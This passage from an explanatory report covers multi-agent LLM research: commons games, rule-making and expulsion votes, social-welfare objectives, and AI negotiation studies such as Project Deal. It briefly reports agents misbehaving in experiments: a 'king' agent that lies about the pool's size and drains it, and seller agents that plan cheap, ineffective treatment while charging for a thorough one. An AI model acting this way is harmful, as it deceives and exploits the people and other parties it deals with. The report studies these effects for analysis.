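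Borah tested eleven models, with five runs of up to 12 rounds for each version of the game. The survival rate is the share of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds. Compared with four equal agents, it fell by 34.5% when the last agent to choose had the same $30 limit as the others, by 72.7% with a king, and by 87.3% when the king could also lie to the others about the size of the pool.

The payoffs suggest that the king and the other players share an interest in preserving the pool. Suppose the other three take $15 each, which leaves $75. A king who takes it all earns $25 and ends the game. A king who takes $15 earns $5 plus a quarter of the remaining $60, or $20 in total, and the pool refills. Over 12 rounds, that comes to $240. Taking everything earns more only in the last round, and in the runs that Borah shows in detail, the kings played by GPT-4o and o3 waited until then to do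 it. The king played by GPT-4o-mini took an average of 96% of what was left, and its runs lasted one round.

The models could do these sums when asked directly. Asked to choose between grabbing the pool and a sustainable plan that paid more over several rounds, six of them chose correctly 92% to 96% of the time. The models could therefore pick out the better plan in a quiz but often didn't follow it in the game. This is a more precise description than Borah's conclusion that the king's behavior, not faulty reasoning, caused the collapses. Distrust might be one reason. If the king expects the others to take the full $30 each in every round, holding back would do little to preserve the pool.

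Among equal agents, five of the six models in Borah's main comparison, including the older GPT-4o-mini, sustained the pool in every run. The game is easier than in 2024, which may explain part of the seemingly large improvement since then. An agent that takes another $3 earns $1 and loses $0.75 from its share of the remainder, so its immediate net gain is only $0.25.

### Groups of up to 256 agents

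The conflict of incentives is clearest in large groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three small models to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a program. In half of the prompts they asked for a strategy that served the group, and in the other half for a selfish one. Because the programs run without further calls to the models, they could test groups of up to 256.

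In the resource game, a restrained agent takes half of its equal share of the stock and a greedy agent takes the whole share. Under the game's regrowth rule, a single greedy agent lowers the next round's stock by 16% in a group of four and by 0.8% in a group of 64. The greedy agent doubles its own catch in both cases, but the damage hardly affects it in the larger group.

The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of higher-earning users. The table shows the results after 2,000 rounds of copying. Welfare is scaled so that 0% is the lowest possible total and 100% is the highest.

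| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Users whose agents serve the group | 56% | 19% |
| Welfare | 91% | 15% |

Small groups do better partly because they are more likely to consist entirely of cooperative agents by chance. If half of all users have an agent that serves the group, one in 16 groups of four will have only such agents. These groups earn a lot, and others copy them. An all-cooperative group of 64 would practically never form by chance.

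Some groups in this study did poorly even without selfish strategies. When all 64 agents used Gemini strategies written to serve the group, welfare reached only about 50%. Gemini's cooperative strategies were more cautious than those of the other models. In another of the study's games, which had four players, they most closely matched a rule of cooperating only if all three other players had just cooperated. Under such a rule, one lapse in a large group is enough to set off many others.

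### Identical agents that can't talk

Copies of one model have a further problem when they must divide something without communicating. Suppose four agents each need a different machine out of four, and all choose at the same time. If they reason identically and pick the same machine, they collide, and after the collision they may all switch to the same alternative. Choosing at random helps only a little. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, show that if $N$ agents draw independently from the same probabilities over $K$ targets, the chance that they all pick different ones is at most

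$$\prod_{m=1}^{N-1}\left(1-\frac{m}{K}\right).$$

For four agents and four machines this is $\tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac14$, or about 9%.

In tests by Yuan and colleagues, labels such as Leader and Follower did not separate the agents, because a label alone doesn't determine who gets what. Asking each agent to predict the others helped when the agents had to split up but made them less reliable when they had to meet at one target. The researchers instead prompted each agent to work out a division of labor for the whole team from what everyone could see, and then to take the part that matched its own label. In GovSim, this raised the total gain to 400, from 207 for agents that predicted one another.

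The agents' goals stayed the same, so much of the earlier loss probably came from failed coordination. The prompt may also have led them to think harder about how much the lake could sustain, in which case some of the improvement came from better judgement.

### Agents that write and vote on their own rules

Human communities often protect a shared resource by making rules for its use. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let five agents do this in a version of the GovSim fishery. An agent can propose a law as a short computer program that caps catches, moves fish between accounts or expels a member. Software tests the program and shows all the agents its effects, and they then decide by majority vote. Each agent needs 7 units a round, and an agent that catches too little and has no savings drops out permanently.

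Rehm ran eight models five times each in every condition. The full-sized lake could supply 50 units a round, and the agents' demand was 35. With this lake, the share of groups that lasted 12 rounds without starvation rose from 52.5% to 75.0% when the agents could make laws, but chance could explain this difference after correction for the number of comparisons. In another condition, the lake shrank until it could supply only 28 units a round, enough for four agents. The share of groups that lasted 12 rounds without starvation was then 0% without laws and 2.5% with them.

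The agents often proposed a remedy and then rejected it. Across all conditions, 17% of proposals would have expelled an agent named in the preview, but only 1.6% of these passed, whereas 35% of proposals to cap catches did. In the shrinking lake, the agents that a bill would have expelled voted for it only 6% of the time. Even the agents it would have spared voted for it only 18% of the time, although they stood to gain, so self-protection alone does not explain the rejections.

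Some rejections were reasonable, because 91 of the 118 bills in the shrinking lake that named someone would have expelled two or more agents, when expelling one early enough would have sufficed. The vote also wasn't the only obstacle to survival. When Rehm let one agent enact laws alone, every expulsion went through, but only 15% of groups survived without starvation.

A separate test varied when the same law would take effect. The law passed 8% of the time when the preview named the agent it would expel immediately, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would come in a later round and the ballot named nobody. Two thirds of the voters' written reasons for the second version mentioned the expulsion, so they had not overlooked it. Not knowing who will lose can make a harsh rule easier to accept, but it also makes it easier to pass one without alerting the agent it will harm.

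The agents' willingness to be expelled also depended heavily on the prompt. Under severe scarcity, they approved their own expulsion 91% of the time when the prompt included a sentence about duty to the community and 2.5% of the time when it included one about self-interest. Such a large effect from one sentence makes it hard to attribute the votes to fixed aims.

Giving the group a reserve of 100 units worked better than relying on sacrifice. At its smallest, the lake falls 7 units short each round, so the reserve would cover 14 such rounds. With the reserve, 11 of 40 groups survived without starvation, and ten of those kept all five members. Extended reasoning also produced 11 successes, but all of them involved expelling someone. Rehm's measure counts both outcomes as survival because an expelled agent has not starved. The only group that succeeded under ordinary voting with the shrinking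 lake had passed a law expelling four agents.

### Giving weight to the group's welfare

Rules limit what agents may do. A developer could instead change what they aim for. Mumcu and Yilmaz (2026), in *Socially-Weighted Alignment*, analyze this for $n$ agents that share a resource with capacity $C$, such as a service that accepts a limited number of requests per minute. Agent $i$ demands $x_i$, and the total demand is $X$. Each unit above capacity costs the group $\beta$, and everyone bears an equal share of this cost. Agent $i$'s payoff is

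$$R_i = x_i - \frac{\beta}{n}\max(0,\, X-C).$$

With 10 agents and $\beta = 4$, an agent that demands one more unit from an overloaded system gains 1 and loses 0.4 from the added overload, so it comes out 0.6 ahead. The group has a net loss of 3. Selfish agents therefore ask for as much as they can.

Now let each agent give weight $\lambda$ to the group's average payoff and $1-\lambda$ to its own. With $W$ for the total of all payoffs, it maximizes

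$$U_i = (1-\lambda)R_i + \lambda\,\frac{W}{n}.$$

Under overload, one more unit changes $R_i$ by $1-\beta/n$ and $W$ by $1-\beta$. Demanding more stops paying when

$$(1-\lambda)\left(1-\frac{\beta}{n}\right) + \lambda\,\frac{1-\beta}{n} \;\leq\; 0.$$

Multiplying by $n$ turns the left side into $(n-\beta) - \lambda(n-1)$, so the threshold is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{n-\beta}{n-1}.$$

For 10 agents and $\beta = 4$, this is 6/9, or 2/3. The group average includes the agent's own payoff, so at $\lambda = 2/3$ the agent gives each of the others only a sixth of the weight it gives itself. The nine others lose 0.4 each, or 3.6 in total, and a sixth of that equals the 0.6 the agent gains.

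The GovSim fishery fits the same formula if the agents refill the lake at once, share the cut in catch equally and don't discount the future. Each extra unit caught then reduces the group's later catch by 2 units, so $\beta = 2$, and with five agents $\lambda^*$ is 3/4. The threshold rises in larger groups. With $\beta = 4$ and 100 agents it is 0.97, so an agent must disregard its own interest almost entirely. Less altruism is enough if the damage grows with the group. When $\beta$ is always 40% of $n$, the threshold stays near 0.6.

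Mumcu and Yilmaz tested the formula with five agents and five small open models. For $\beta = 1.6$, the predicted threshold is 0.85. Overload was common at low $\lambda$ and fell sharply as $\lambda$ approached 0.85. They also tested one model with $\beta = 3$, where the predicted threshold is 0.5. The system was persistently overloaded when $\lambda$ was below 0.5 and consistently within capacity from 0.5 upward.

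These tests say little about language models. The models only proposed possible demands, and a formula scored the proposals and chose among them. The formula also differed from the theorem's, because the private score was simply the agent's demand divided by the largest allowed demand $x_{\max}$, with no congestion cost. If the group score is welfare divided by capacity, as the paper suggests, this rule stops rewarding over-use at

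$$\lambda = \frac{C}{C + x_{\max}(\beta-1)},$$

which doesn't depend on the number of agents at all. With the paper's capacity of 20 and a largest demand of, say, 10, the two thresholds would be 0.77 and 0.5, close to the theorem's. All the tests used five agents, so they couldn't reveal the difference.

The theorem also doesn't determine how the agents divide the resource. Above the threshold, every agent wants more until the total reaches capacity, and none wants to push the total past it. Any division that adds up to exactly $C$ is therefore an equilibrium, including one in which a few agents take everything.

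### Training agents for a fair outcome

Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, address the division by having agents maximize the sum of the logarithms of everyone's payoffs. This is equivalent to maximizing the product of the payoffs, which is Nash welfare with a fallback of zero. Each agent gives weight 1 to the logarithm of its own payoff and weight $\alpha$ to the logarithm of each other agent's payoff.

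In a prisoner's dilemma, let $R$ be the payoff for mutual cooperation, $T$ the payoff for defecting alone and $S$ the payoff for cooperating alone. Cooperation is an equilibrium if $(1+\alpha)\log R \geq \log T + \alpha\log S$, which gives

$$\alpha \geq \frac{\log T - \log R}{\log R - \log S}.$$

Zero has no logarithm, so this example adds 1 to every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma from the start of this report. Then $T = 6$, $R = 4$ and $S = 1$, and the threshold is 0.29. With plain payoffs instead of logarithms, it would be 2/3. Logarithms make cooperation easier to sustain because they give more weight to the victim's loss, from 4 to 1, than to the defector's gain, from 4 to 6. But the threshold depends on the constant added, and adding 10 instead of 1 raises it to 0.55. Even with 1 added, mutual defection remains an equilibrium until $\alpha$ reaches 0.63, so agents at the 0.29 threshold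 could still end up defecting.

Xu and colleagues then trained seven agents in CleanUp, a game in which agents earn points by picking apples. The apples stop growing if the river gets too dirty, and an agent can't clean the river and pick apples at the same time. Agents trained to maximize the sum of everyone's rewards picked about 40 apples per game. Two of them picked apples while the others cleaned or did nothing. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets the same, was near 0.8. Agents trained to maximize the sum of the logarithms of those rewards picked about 120 apples per game and shared them fairly evenly.

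The sum of rewards also ranks 120 apples above 40, so fairness and efficiency don't conflict here. The difference arose in learning, because an agent that is rewarded for every apple, whoever picks it, has trouble telling which of its own actions helped. Xu and colleagues offer a similar explanation, which also fits their finding that, among the agents trained on logarithms, those with $\alpha = 0.7$ picked the most apples and those with $\alpha = 1$ the fewest.

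These agents learned by trial and error and were not language models. The researchers note that the seven agents had plenty of apples, that newer training methods might improve the results for the plain sum, and that they have not proved that their own method converges to an equilibrium.

### When only some agents hold back

Mumcu and Yilmaz assume that every agent has the same $\lambda$. In practice, one company might sell agents that consider the group while another sells agents that don't. The table applies the Mumcu and Yilmaz model to 10 agents, with $\beta = 4$, a capacity of 100 and a maximum demand of 20 per agent. Selfish agents always demand 20. Agents above the threshold cut their demand until the overload is gone or their demand reaches zero. The table assumes that they share the cuts equally.

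| Selfish agents | Each selfish agent gets | Each restrained agent gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 | 100 |
| 3 | 20 | 5.7 | 100 |
| 5 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| 7 | 4 | −16 | −20 |
| 10 | −20 | – | −200 |

With up to five selfish agents, the system appears to work well from the outside because it runs exactly at capacity and the total is as high as possible. But the restrained agents bear the whole burden of achieving this, and their principals would do better to switch to the selfish product. With more than five selfish agents, the system is overloaded even though the restrained agents demand nothing.

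A developer that builds concern for the group into its agents puts its own customers at a disadvantage, unless something such as a tax or a contract also restrains everyone else. Users who compare results would notice this disadvantage. In simulations by Willis and colleagues, imitation drove out most of the cooperative agents in groups of 64 for this reason.

Restraint can still benefit the agents that practice it if there are enough of them. With three selfish agents, the other seven get 5.7 each if they all cut back and −20 each if they all turn selfish too. But each of the seven would gain by being the only one to turn selfish.

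### From text games to real computing and energy

Some of these problems have already occurred outside simulations. Willis and colleagues cite AI companies' crawlers that competed to download training data from small code-hosting sites and accidentally took some of the sites offline. Mumcu and Yilmaz describe a similar risk for agents that share access to an online service. If every agent aggressively retries failed requests, together they can exceed the service's limit and lock everyone out.

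The congestion model suits cases like these better than the fishery model does. Unused computing time doesn't grow the way a fish stock does, and an overloaded server usually regains its full capacity once traffic drops. An empty battery can charge from solar panels, whereas the reserve in the energy study regrew only if some energy was left or the households put some in. That assumption made depletion hard to reverse. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe the reserve as an abstraction with limited direct application to real storage systems.

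Text games also remove obstacles that real agents would face. The energy agents saw the exact state of the reserve and its expected regrowth every round, while real agents might have to guess how much others are using. In other ways overuse is easier to control in real systems, because an operator can meter each user, set a quota or cut off an agent that takes too much. Most of the models in these experiments were small or ran with little reasoning effort. Stronger models may misjudge consequences less often, but in a large group a better-informed selfish agent would still benefit from taking more.

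## AI agents that buy and sell for people

Either party to a sale can walk away, unlike the users of a shared lake or server, so a sale normally goes ahead only if both expect to gain. They still have to agree on a price, which determines how much each gains.

Suppose a seller will take 40 or more for a used bicycle and a buyer will pay up to 60. A sale at any price in between creates a total gain of 20.

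| Price | Seller gains | Buyer gains | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 10 | 20 | **10** | **100** |
| 57 | 17 | 3 | 20 | 3 | 51 |

The sum is the same at both prices, so a utilitarian who counts money equally for everyone has no reason to prefer either. The minimum and the product are both higher at 50.

### The Nash bargaining solution

In 1950 John Nash proposed that two bargainers will settle on the deal with the highest product of gains over their fallbacks. Economists call this deal the Nash bargaining solution. For the bicycle, the product is $(p-40)(60-p)$, which is highest at $p = 50$. Nash derived the rule from four conditions:

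- The deal is Pareto-optimal.
- If the two parties are in identical positions, they gain the same amount.
- Changing the zero or the unit of one party's utility scale doesn't change the deal.
- Removing options that the parties would not have chosen doesn't change the deal.

The proof is short if the parties may also randomize between deals. We can rescale the utilities so that each party gains 1 from the deal with the highest product. No available pair of gains $(x, y)$ can then add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that pair, and otherwise the original deal, would have a higher product than the original deal. If every pair with $x + y \leq 2$ were available, the parties would be in identical positions, and the first two conditions would give them 1 each. By the fourth condition, removing the pairs that aren't available leaves this choice unchanged. By the third,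 rescaling doesn't affect which deal is chosen, so the deal with the highest product is also the choice under the original utilities.

These conditions don't account for bargaining skill. If another buyer offers the seller 50, the price rises to 55 because the seller has a better fallback, but using a more skilled agent doesn't raise the price. To allow for unequal bargaining power, economists often maximize $(p-40)^{\alpha}(60-p)^{1-\alpha}$ instead, which gives $p = 40 + 20\alpha$. A price of 57 then corresponds to $\alpha = 0.85$. Like the passengers' unequal weights in the Autobahn example, $\alpha$ describes which side gained more but doesn't explain why.

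### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured how much an agent's skill is worth in trades of real goods. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each received a $100 budget and had an interview of less than ten minutes with the language model Claude about what they wanted to sell and buy. Agents based on Claude then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on the company's chat platform without consulting anyone.

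The researchers ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model, represented everybody. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The participants didn't know about this difference. Only the deals from one of the all-Opus markets were carried out. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then met to hand over the goods.

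Across the four markets, 161 items sold at least twice, which let the researchers compare prices for the same item. An Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, when the median price was only $12. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. The other three markets, two of them mixed, averaged 199 deals, which gives no sign that weaker agents reduced trade overall. Some of the Opus users' extra deals may therefore have been ones that Haiku users would otherwise have made.

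People didn't seem to notice the difference between Opus and Haiku agents. On a seven-point fairness scale, where 4 meant a deal favored neither side, they rated Opus agents' deals 4.05 on average and Haiku agents' deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. This is weak evidence that nobody could tell the difference, because 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant. The fairness averages could also be near 4 because people thought some deals unfairly favored one side and others the opposite side.

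Users couldn't make up for a weak model by giving it tougher instructions. Sellers who told their agents to bargain aggressively got higher prices, but almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices.

All the participants were volunteers from one AI company, trading with colleagues and spending their employer's money. Anthropic points out that it didn't make the market especially competitive. The gap might be wider among strangers who want to exploit a weak agent. The deals were also not random, so part of the price advantage may come from choosing better trading partners rather than from better haggling.

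### Skill, provider and patience

Stronger models also get better prices in simulated negotiations, especially when they are buying. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models negotiate over real electronics, vehicles and houses. They treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared prices in 39 negotiations that ended in a deal under every pairing. Compared with negotiations in which DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, the average price was about 1% to 2% higher when a weak model bought from it and 7% to 14% lower when a weak model sold to it.

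The paper describes the second result as a loss of earnings, but the figures are changes in price. A seller's costs don't fall with the price, so profit falls by a larger percentage than the price does. If costs were 80% of the original price, a 14% price cut would remove about 70% of the profit. The average price was $1.4 million, so these figures mostly reflect house sales.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) studied a contract between businesses. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, but the seller doesn't. They negotiate a quantity and a total payment in at most ten rounds. When GPT-5.2 negotiated with the weaker GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 earned an average of $931 as the seller and $824 as the buyer, while GPT-5-mini earned $680 as the seller and $562 as the buyer.

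A capable model can still bargain poorly. Against the top models of other providers, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the gains as a seller, compared with 43% for GPT-5.2 and 48% for Gemini-3-Pro. A firm that chose its sales agent from a general ranking of models could easily miss this weakness.

Of the factors that the researchers varied in the main experiment, patience had by far the largest effect on the split. In Ariel Rubinstein's standard model of alternating offers, the proposer offers just enough to make the other side prefer accepting now to waiting. If the proposer's discount factor is $\delta_1$ and the other side's is $\delta_2$, the proposer's share is

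$$\frac{1-\delta_2}{1-\delta_1\delta_2}.$$

The proposer's equilibrium share is 53% if both discount factors are 0.9, and 94% if the proposer's is 0.9 and the other side's is 0.4. The language models' splits shifted in the predicted direction but were more even than in equilibrium. With a very impatient buyer, the buyer got 40%, compared with 13% in equilibrium. With a very impatient seller, the buyer got 71%, compared with 91% in equilibrium.

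These agents' patience was a number in their prompts, so a firm could set it however it liked. When delay was moderately costly to the firm (a discount factor of 0.7), seven of the nine models earned more on average as sellers when prompted with 0.9 instead. Liang and Xu changed only one side's number at a time, and they leave open what happens when both sides exaggerate.

### Transfers and destroyed value

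When GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini swapped roles, about $250 moved from one side to the other, but the total gain hardly changed ($1,493 versus $1,504). Losses of this kind are transfers between the two sides.

Other mistakes destroy value. If the bicycle's seller holds out for 61, there is no sale and the gain of 20 is lost. Value can also be lost through a sale. If the bicycle is worth only 30 to the buyer but the buyer's agent pays 45 for it, the seller gains 5 and the buyer loses 15, so together they are 10 worse off than without the sale.

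Liang and Xu told every agent to reject deals that would lose it money. Such deals still made up 19.2% of the weakest models' agreements, or 22.4% when both sides were equally patient. The table compares these rates with how much of the highest possible total gain was lost, and why.

| Models | Deals at a loss for one side | Lost to failed talks | Lost in loss-making deals | Lost to poor terms | Total lost |
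|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 19.2% | 3.2% | 1.7% | 4.1% | 9.0% |
| Middle | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 3.4% | 3.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Loss-making deals were common among the weakest models but destroyed little value. In one deal, a buyer with low demand offered $2,400 for 40 units that would bring in $2,161 on average, for an expected loss of $239. The seller made a profit of $1,200, and 40 units was the quantity that maximized the total gain. A regulator who looked only at total gains would therefore miss the buyer's loss.

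Poor terms reduced the total gain more. If a buyer with high demand orders 60 units instead of 80, the gain falls by 17%. Buyers have a reason to order too little, because a large order reveals that they can afford to pay more.

Delay could also reduce the gain from a deal. The models took about three rounds to agree, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium, which left only 66% of the possible gain at the discount factors in their prompts. Since a round takes seconds, Liang and Xu treat this figure as a stress test rather than a real loss.

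The failures that Zhu and colleagues found also include both transfers and losses. Some buyers' agents revealed a generous budget and then paid more than the list price, which transferred money to the seller. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded its budget in 12% of cases. In some tests the budget was below the seller's cost, so any deal destroyed value if the budget reflected what the product was worth to the buyer. Other negotiations ran to the 30-round limit, most often at low budgets, where there was often no acceptable deal, so they mainly wasted computing time.

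### Long lists and first offers

A buyer's agent first has to find a seller to bargain with. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied this step using a simulated market built at Microsoft, with up to 100 customers' agents and 300 businesses' agents. In one version, each customer wants certain dishes and amenities, such as outdoor seating. To the customer, a restaurant that meets every requirement is worth twice the average price of the dishes, and any other restaurant is worth nothing.

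If the dishes usually cost $10, a suitable meal is worth $20. Paying $12 for it instead of $8 transfers $4 to the restaurant, while ordering from a restaurant without the seating loses the whole $20 of value. Both reduce consumer welfare, the study's main measure, which is the customers' total surplus.

With perfect search, which showed each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash brought customer welfare close to the maximum. Welfare was lower with realistic search, where agents wrote their own queries and paged through the results, but the commercial models still did better than a rule that picked the cheapest restaurant with the right menu and ignored amenities.

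When the search returned 100 results instead of three, consumer welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however long the list was. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but its outcomes were no better.

All the models also tended to accept the first offer, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. Bansal and colleagues suspect the two problems are connected, because a long list leads an agent to contact more unsuitable businesses, and one of these may reply first. If real agents behaved like this, a restaurant would gain more from answering quickly than from charging less. The data were synthetic, though, and the researchers think better agents or a different market design might remove the effect of long lists.

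### Sellers who know more than buyers

A car owner often can't tell whether a repair was necessary, even afterwards. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulates this kind of market with GPT-5.1 as both buyers and sellers. Each buyer has a big problem or a small one with equal probability, and only the seller knows which. Solving the problem is worth 10 to the buyer. The seller can provide a thorough treatment, which costs the seller 6 and solves either problem, or a cheap one, which costs 2 and solves only a small problem. A buyer who stays out of the market gets 1.6.

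If the buyer's problem is small, a seller who provides the cheap treatment but charges for the thorough one just transfers money from the buyer to itself. Giving the cheap treatment to a buyer with a big problem destroys value, because the seller spends 2 on a treatment that doesn't work when spending 6 would have produced a benefit of 10.

In a single round without rules, buyers stayed away unless sellers were told to maximize the joint payoff. Under a liability rule that obliged sellers to solve the problem, every buyer took part. Sellers still overcharged, but this only changed how buyers and sellers split the gain.

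Over 16 rounds, competition lowered prices and most buyers returned even without liability. But sellers instructed to maximize their own payoff almost always intended to give the cheap treatment for big problems. Four buyers and four sellers together earned about 15 per round out of a possible 24. When buyers could recognize sellers from earlier rounds, the total fell below 10. The buyers earned 55 over the whole game, although they could have earned 102 by staying out. Recognition raised the total when sellers had no stated objective, so it isn't a reliable remedy.

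The buyers paid attention to prices and ignored the sellers' incentives. In one version, sellers had to charge for the treatment they actually gave. They charged an average of 4 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the thorough one, and their profits were 2 and 1 respectively, so buyers should have expected the cheap treatment every time. All the buyers bought, even though the cheap treatment is worth 5 on average and would leave them with 1, less than the 1.6 from staying out.

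Sellers instructed to maximize the joint payoff were mostly honest, and the joint payoff was about 90% of the maximum. But they charged so little that they lost money, so a firm has little reason to give that instruction.

### Cheap bargaining over externalities

Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people can settle an externality themselves if bargaining costs nothing and the law is clear about who may do what. Suppose a café's fan disturbs a neighbor, who would pay up to 30 for quiet, and a quieter fan would cost the café 20. The café will replace the fan whichever of them the law favors, and the law only affects who pays. The café pays if the neighbor has a right to quiet, but if the café has a right to make noise, the neighbor pays it between 20 and 30 to replace the fan.

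The neighbor and the café might each have to spend 8 worth of time and legal advice to reach a deal that is worth 10 to them together, so the noise continues. Agents that could negotiate with almost no time or expense would remove this obstacle. Bansal and colleagues argue that conversations between agents can uncover, with little effort, options that people would need a phone call to find. Project Deal supports this to some extent, since its agents traded goods with a median price of $12, and few people would spend an evening haggling over such items. But the agents did not bargain over externalities such as noise.

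Making negotiation easier doesn't make people honest. The neighbor's agent can claim that quiet is worth only 21, and the café's agent can claim that the fan costs 29. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if each side's value is private and the possible values overlap, no voluntary procedure can secure every worthwhile trade without outside money. If both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, even the best procedure allows a trade only when the buyer's value is at least 25 above the seller's. That captures 84% of the possible gains, and more skillful agents can't raise that share.

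Large groups also face a social dilemma. Suppose a factory's smoke does $1 of damage to each of 100 households, and a filter costs $50. Each household's agent does best to say that its owner doesn't mind the smoke and let the others pay. Faster negotiation alone doesn't change this incentive.

### Unequal access to strong agents

If the café has the right to make noise and a much better agent, the neighbor may pay 29 for quiet that is worth 30. The café then gets nine tenths of the gain, but the neighbor is still slightly better off than with no deal. When cheap agents make deals possible that would not otherwise happen, people can object that unequal skill divides the gain unfairly, but someone with a weak agent is still better off than someone with none.

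The objection is stronger if negotiation replaces a fixed price. If a shop that charged everyone 50 has its agent bargain with each customer instead, customers with good agents may pay 45 and those with poor agents 57, which leaves the second group worse off than before. Zhu and colleagues are concerned about consumers who use small models on their phones to deal with merchants that use large models in the cloud. A merchant can also test its agent against many others before using it, which few households could do.

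Buying a better agent may not help everyone at once. Suppose Opus costs $1 more per sale than Haiku, and prices respond as in Project Deal. The table shows the change in each side's payoff, in dollars, relative to when both use Haiku. The seller's change is listed first.

| | Buyer uses Haiku | Buyer uses Opus |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller uses Haiku** | 0, 0 | −2.45, 1.45 |
| **Seller uses Opus** | 1.68, −2.68 | −0.77, −1.23 |

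This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better with Opus whatever the other uses, but when both use it, the price barely changes and both pay for the upgrade. The calculation leaves out any value that stronger agents create. In the supply-chain negotiations, the strongest models secured 98.9% of the possible gain and the weakest 91.0%, so two firms with large contracts could both profit from upgrading. There is much less value to create in the sale of a $12 item when only the price is negotiable.

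Giving both sides the same model would remove the difference in skill, but the gain could still be split very unevenly. In Liang and Xu's experiments, buyers got 38% of the gain when GPT-5.2 played both sides and 91% when Qwen3-Max did.

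## Payments, contracts and readable programs that change the equilibrium

When a buyer and a seller both pay for stronger agents and gain nothing from them, they are in a prisoner's dilemma that neither can escape alone. But people can often change the game so that cooperating is each player's best choice.

### A fine on defection

Suppose an authority fines anyone who defects in the standard prisoner's dilemma. The table shows A's payoff, with the original values in the first row.

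| Fine | Both cooperate | Only A defects | Only B defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 0 | −1.5 |

With any fine above 2, A does better by cooperating whatever B does, and the same holds for B. So both cooperate, and neither pays the fine.

With a fine between 1 and 2, A should cooperate if B defects and defect if B cooperates. Game theorists call this game Chicken, after two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. With a fine of 1.5, one player can defect and get 3.5 while the other cooperates and gets 0, and neither gains by switching alone.

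To set the fine, the authority has to know how much a player gains by defecting, measured in the same unit as the fine. It also has to know who defected. If it catches only half of all defectors, the fine must exceed 4. If it also fines one in ten cooperators by mistake, the fine must exceed 5, and each cooperator loses at least 0.5 on average.

Pigou's remedy was a tax equal to the harm that a choice does to others. In this game, defecting lowers the other player's payoff by 3 or 4, depending on what that player does. An authority that taxes this harm doesn't need to know what the defector gains. Suppose A would get 7 instead of 5 by defecting alone, which would raise the players' total payoff from 6 to 7. A tax of 3 would still let A defect, while a fine of 5 would deter A.

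In Pigou's two-road example, the toll on the narrow road should equal the value of half a minute, because each driver on it delays the others by half a minute in total when 500 drivers use it. If the authority thinks drivers value a minute at 20 cents, it will charge 10 cents. If drivers actually value a minute at 40 cents, 750 of them will take the narrow road, and the total delay will be 812.5 minutes instead of 750.

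### Learning how much to pay

An authority that doesn't know an agent's preferences can sometimes learn them from how the agent responds to different offers. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) analyses a payer, such as an insurer, that rewards an agent for some of its actions. The agent's actions affect both parties and change the situation they face next.

Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total reward that the agent expects if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and then does whatever is best for itself. The smallest payment that will get it to choose $a$ is

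$$\tau^*(s,a) = \max_{a'} Q(s,a') - Q(s,a).$$

In the prisoner's dilemma, if B always cooperates, A would need a payment of 5 − 3 = 2 to cooperate as well.

Helou's mechanism finds this number by repeatedly halving a range. Suppose B knows only that the number lies between 0 and 5. B offers 2.5 for a long series of rounds, and A cooperates almost every time. B then tries 1.25 and 1.875, and A defects at both. At 2.19, A cooperates again, so the number must lie between 1.875 and 2.19. Once the estimates are close enough, the payer uses a standard learning algorithm to find out which actions are worth paying for.

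A selfish payer has reason to choose what is best for both parties together. The payment covers exactly what the agent gives up, so the payer is left with the total welfare minus a constant. When B pays A 2, the total rises from 5 to 6 and B ends up with 1 instead of 0. A gets 5 with or without the deal, so B keeps the whole gain.

Helou proves that the average welfare loss per episode shrinks towards zero under two main conditions. First, the agent must learn well enough that its total shortfall against its best fixed policy grows more slowly than the number of episodes $T$. Second, every situation must come up often enough during each series of offers. The loss may shrink slowly. If the agent's shortfall grows like $T^{0.5}$ and each series lasts $T^{0.8}$ episodes, the bound on the average loss from the first phase is about 0.1 after 100,000 episodes and 0.01 after ten billion, ignoring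 constants and logarithms.

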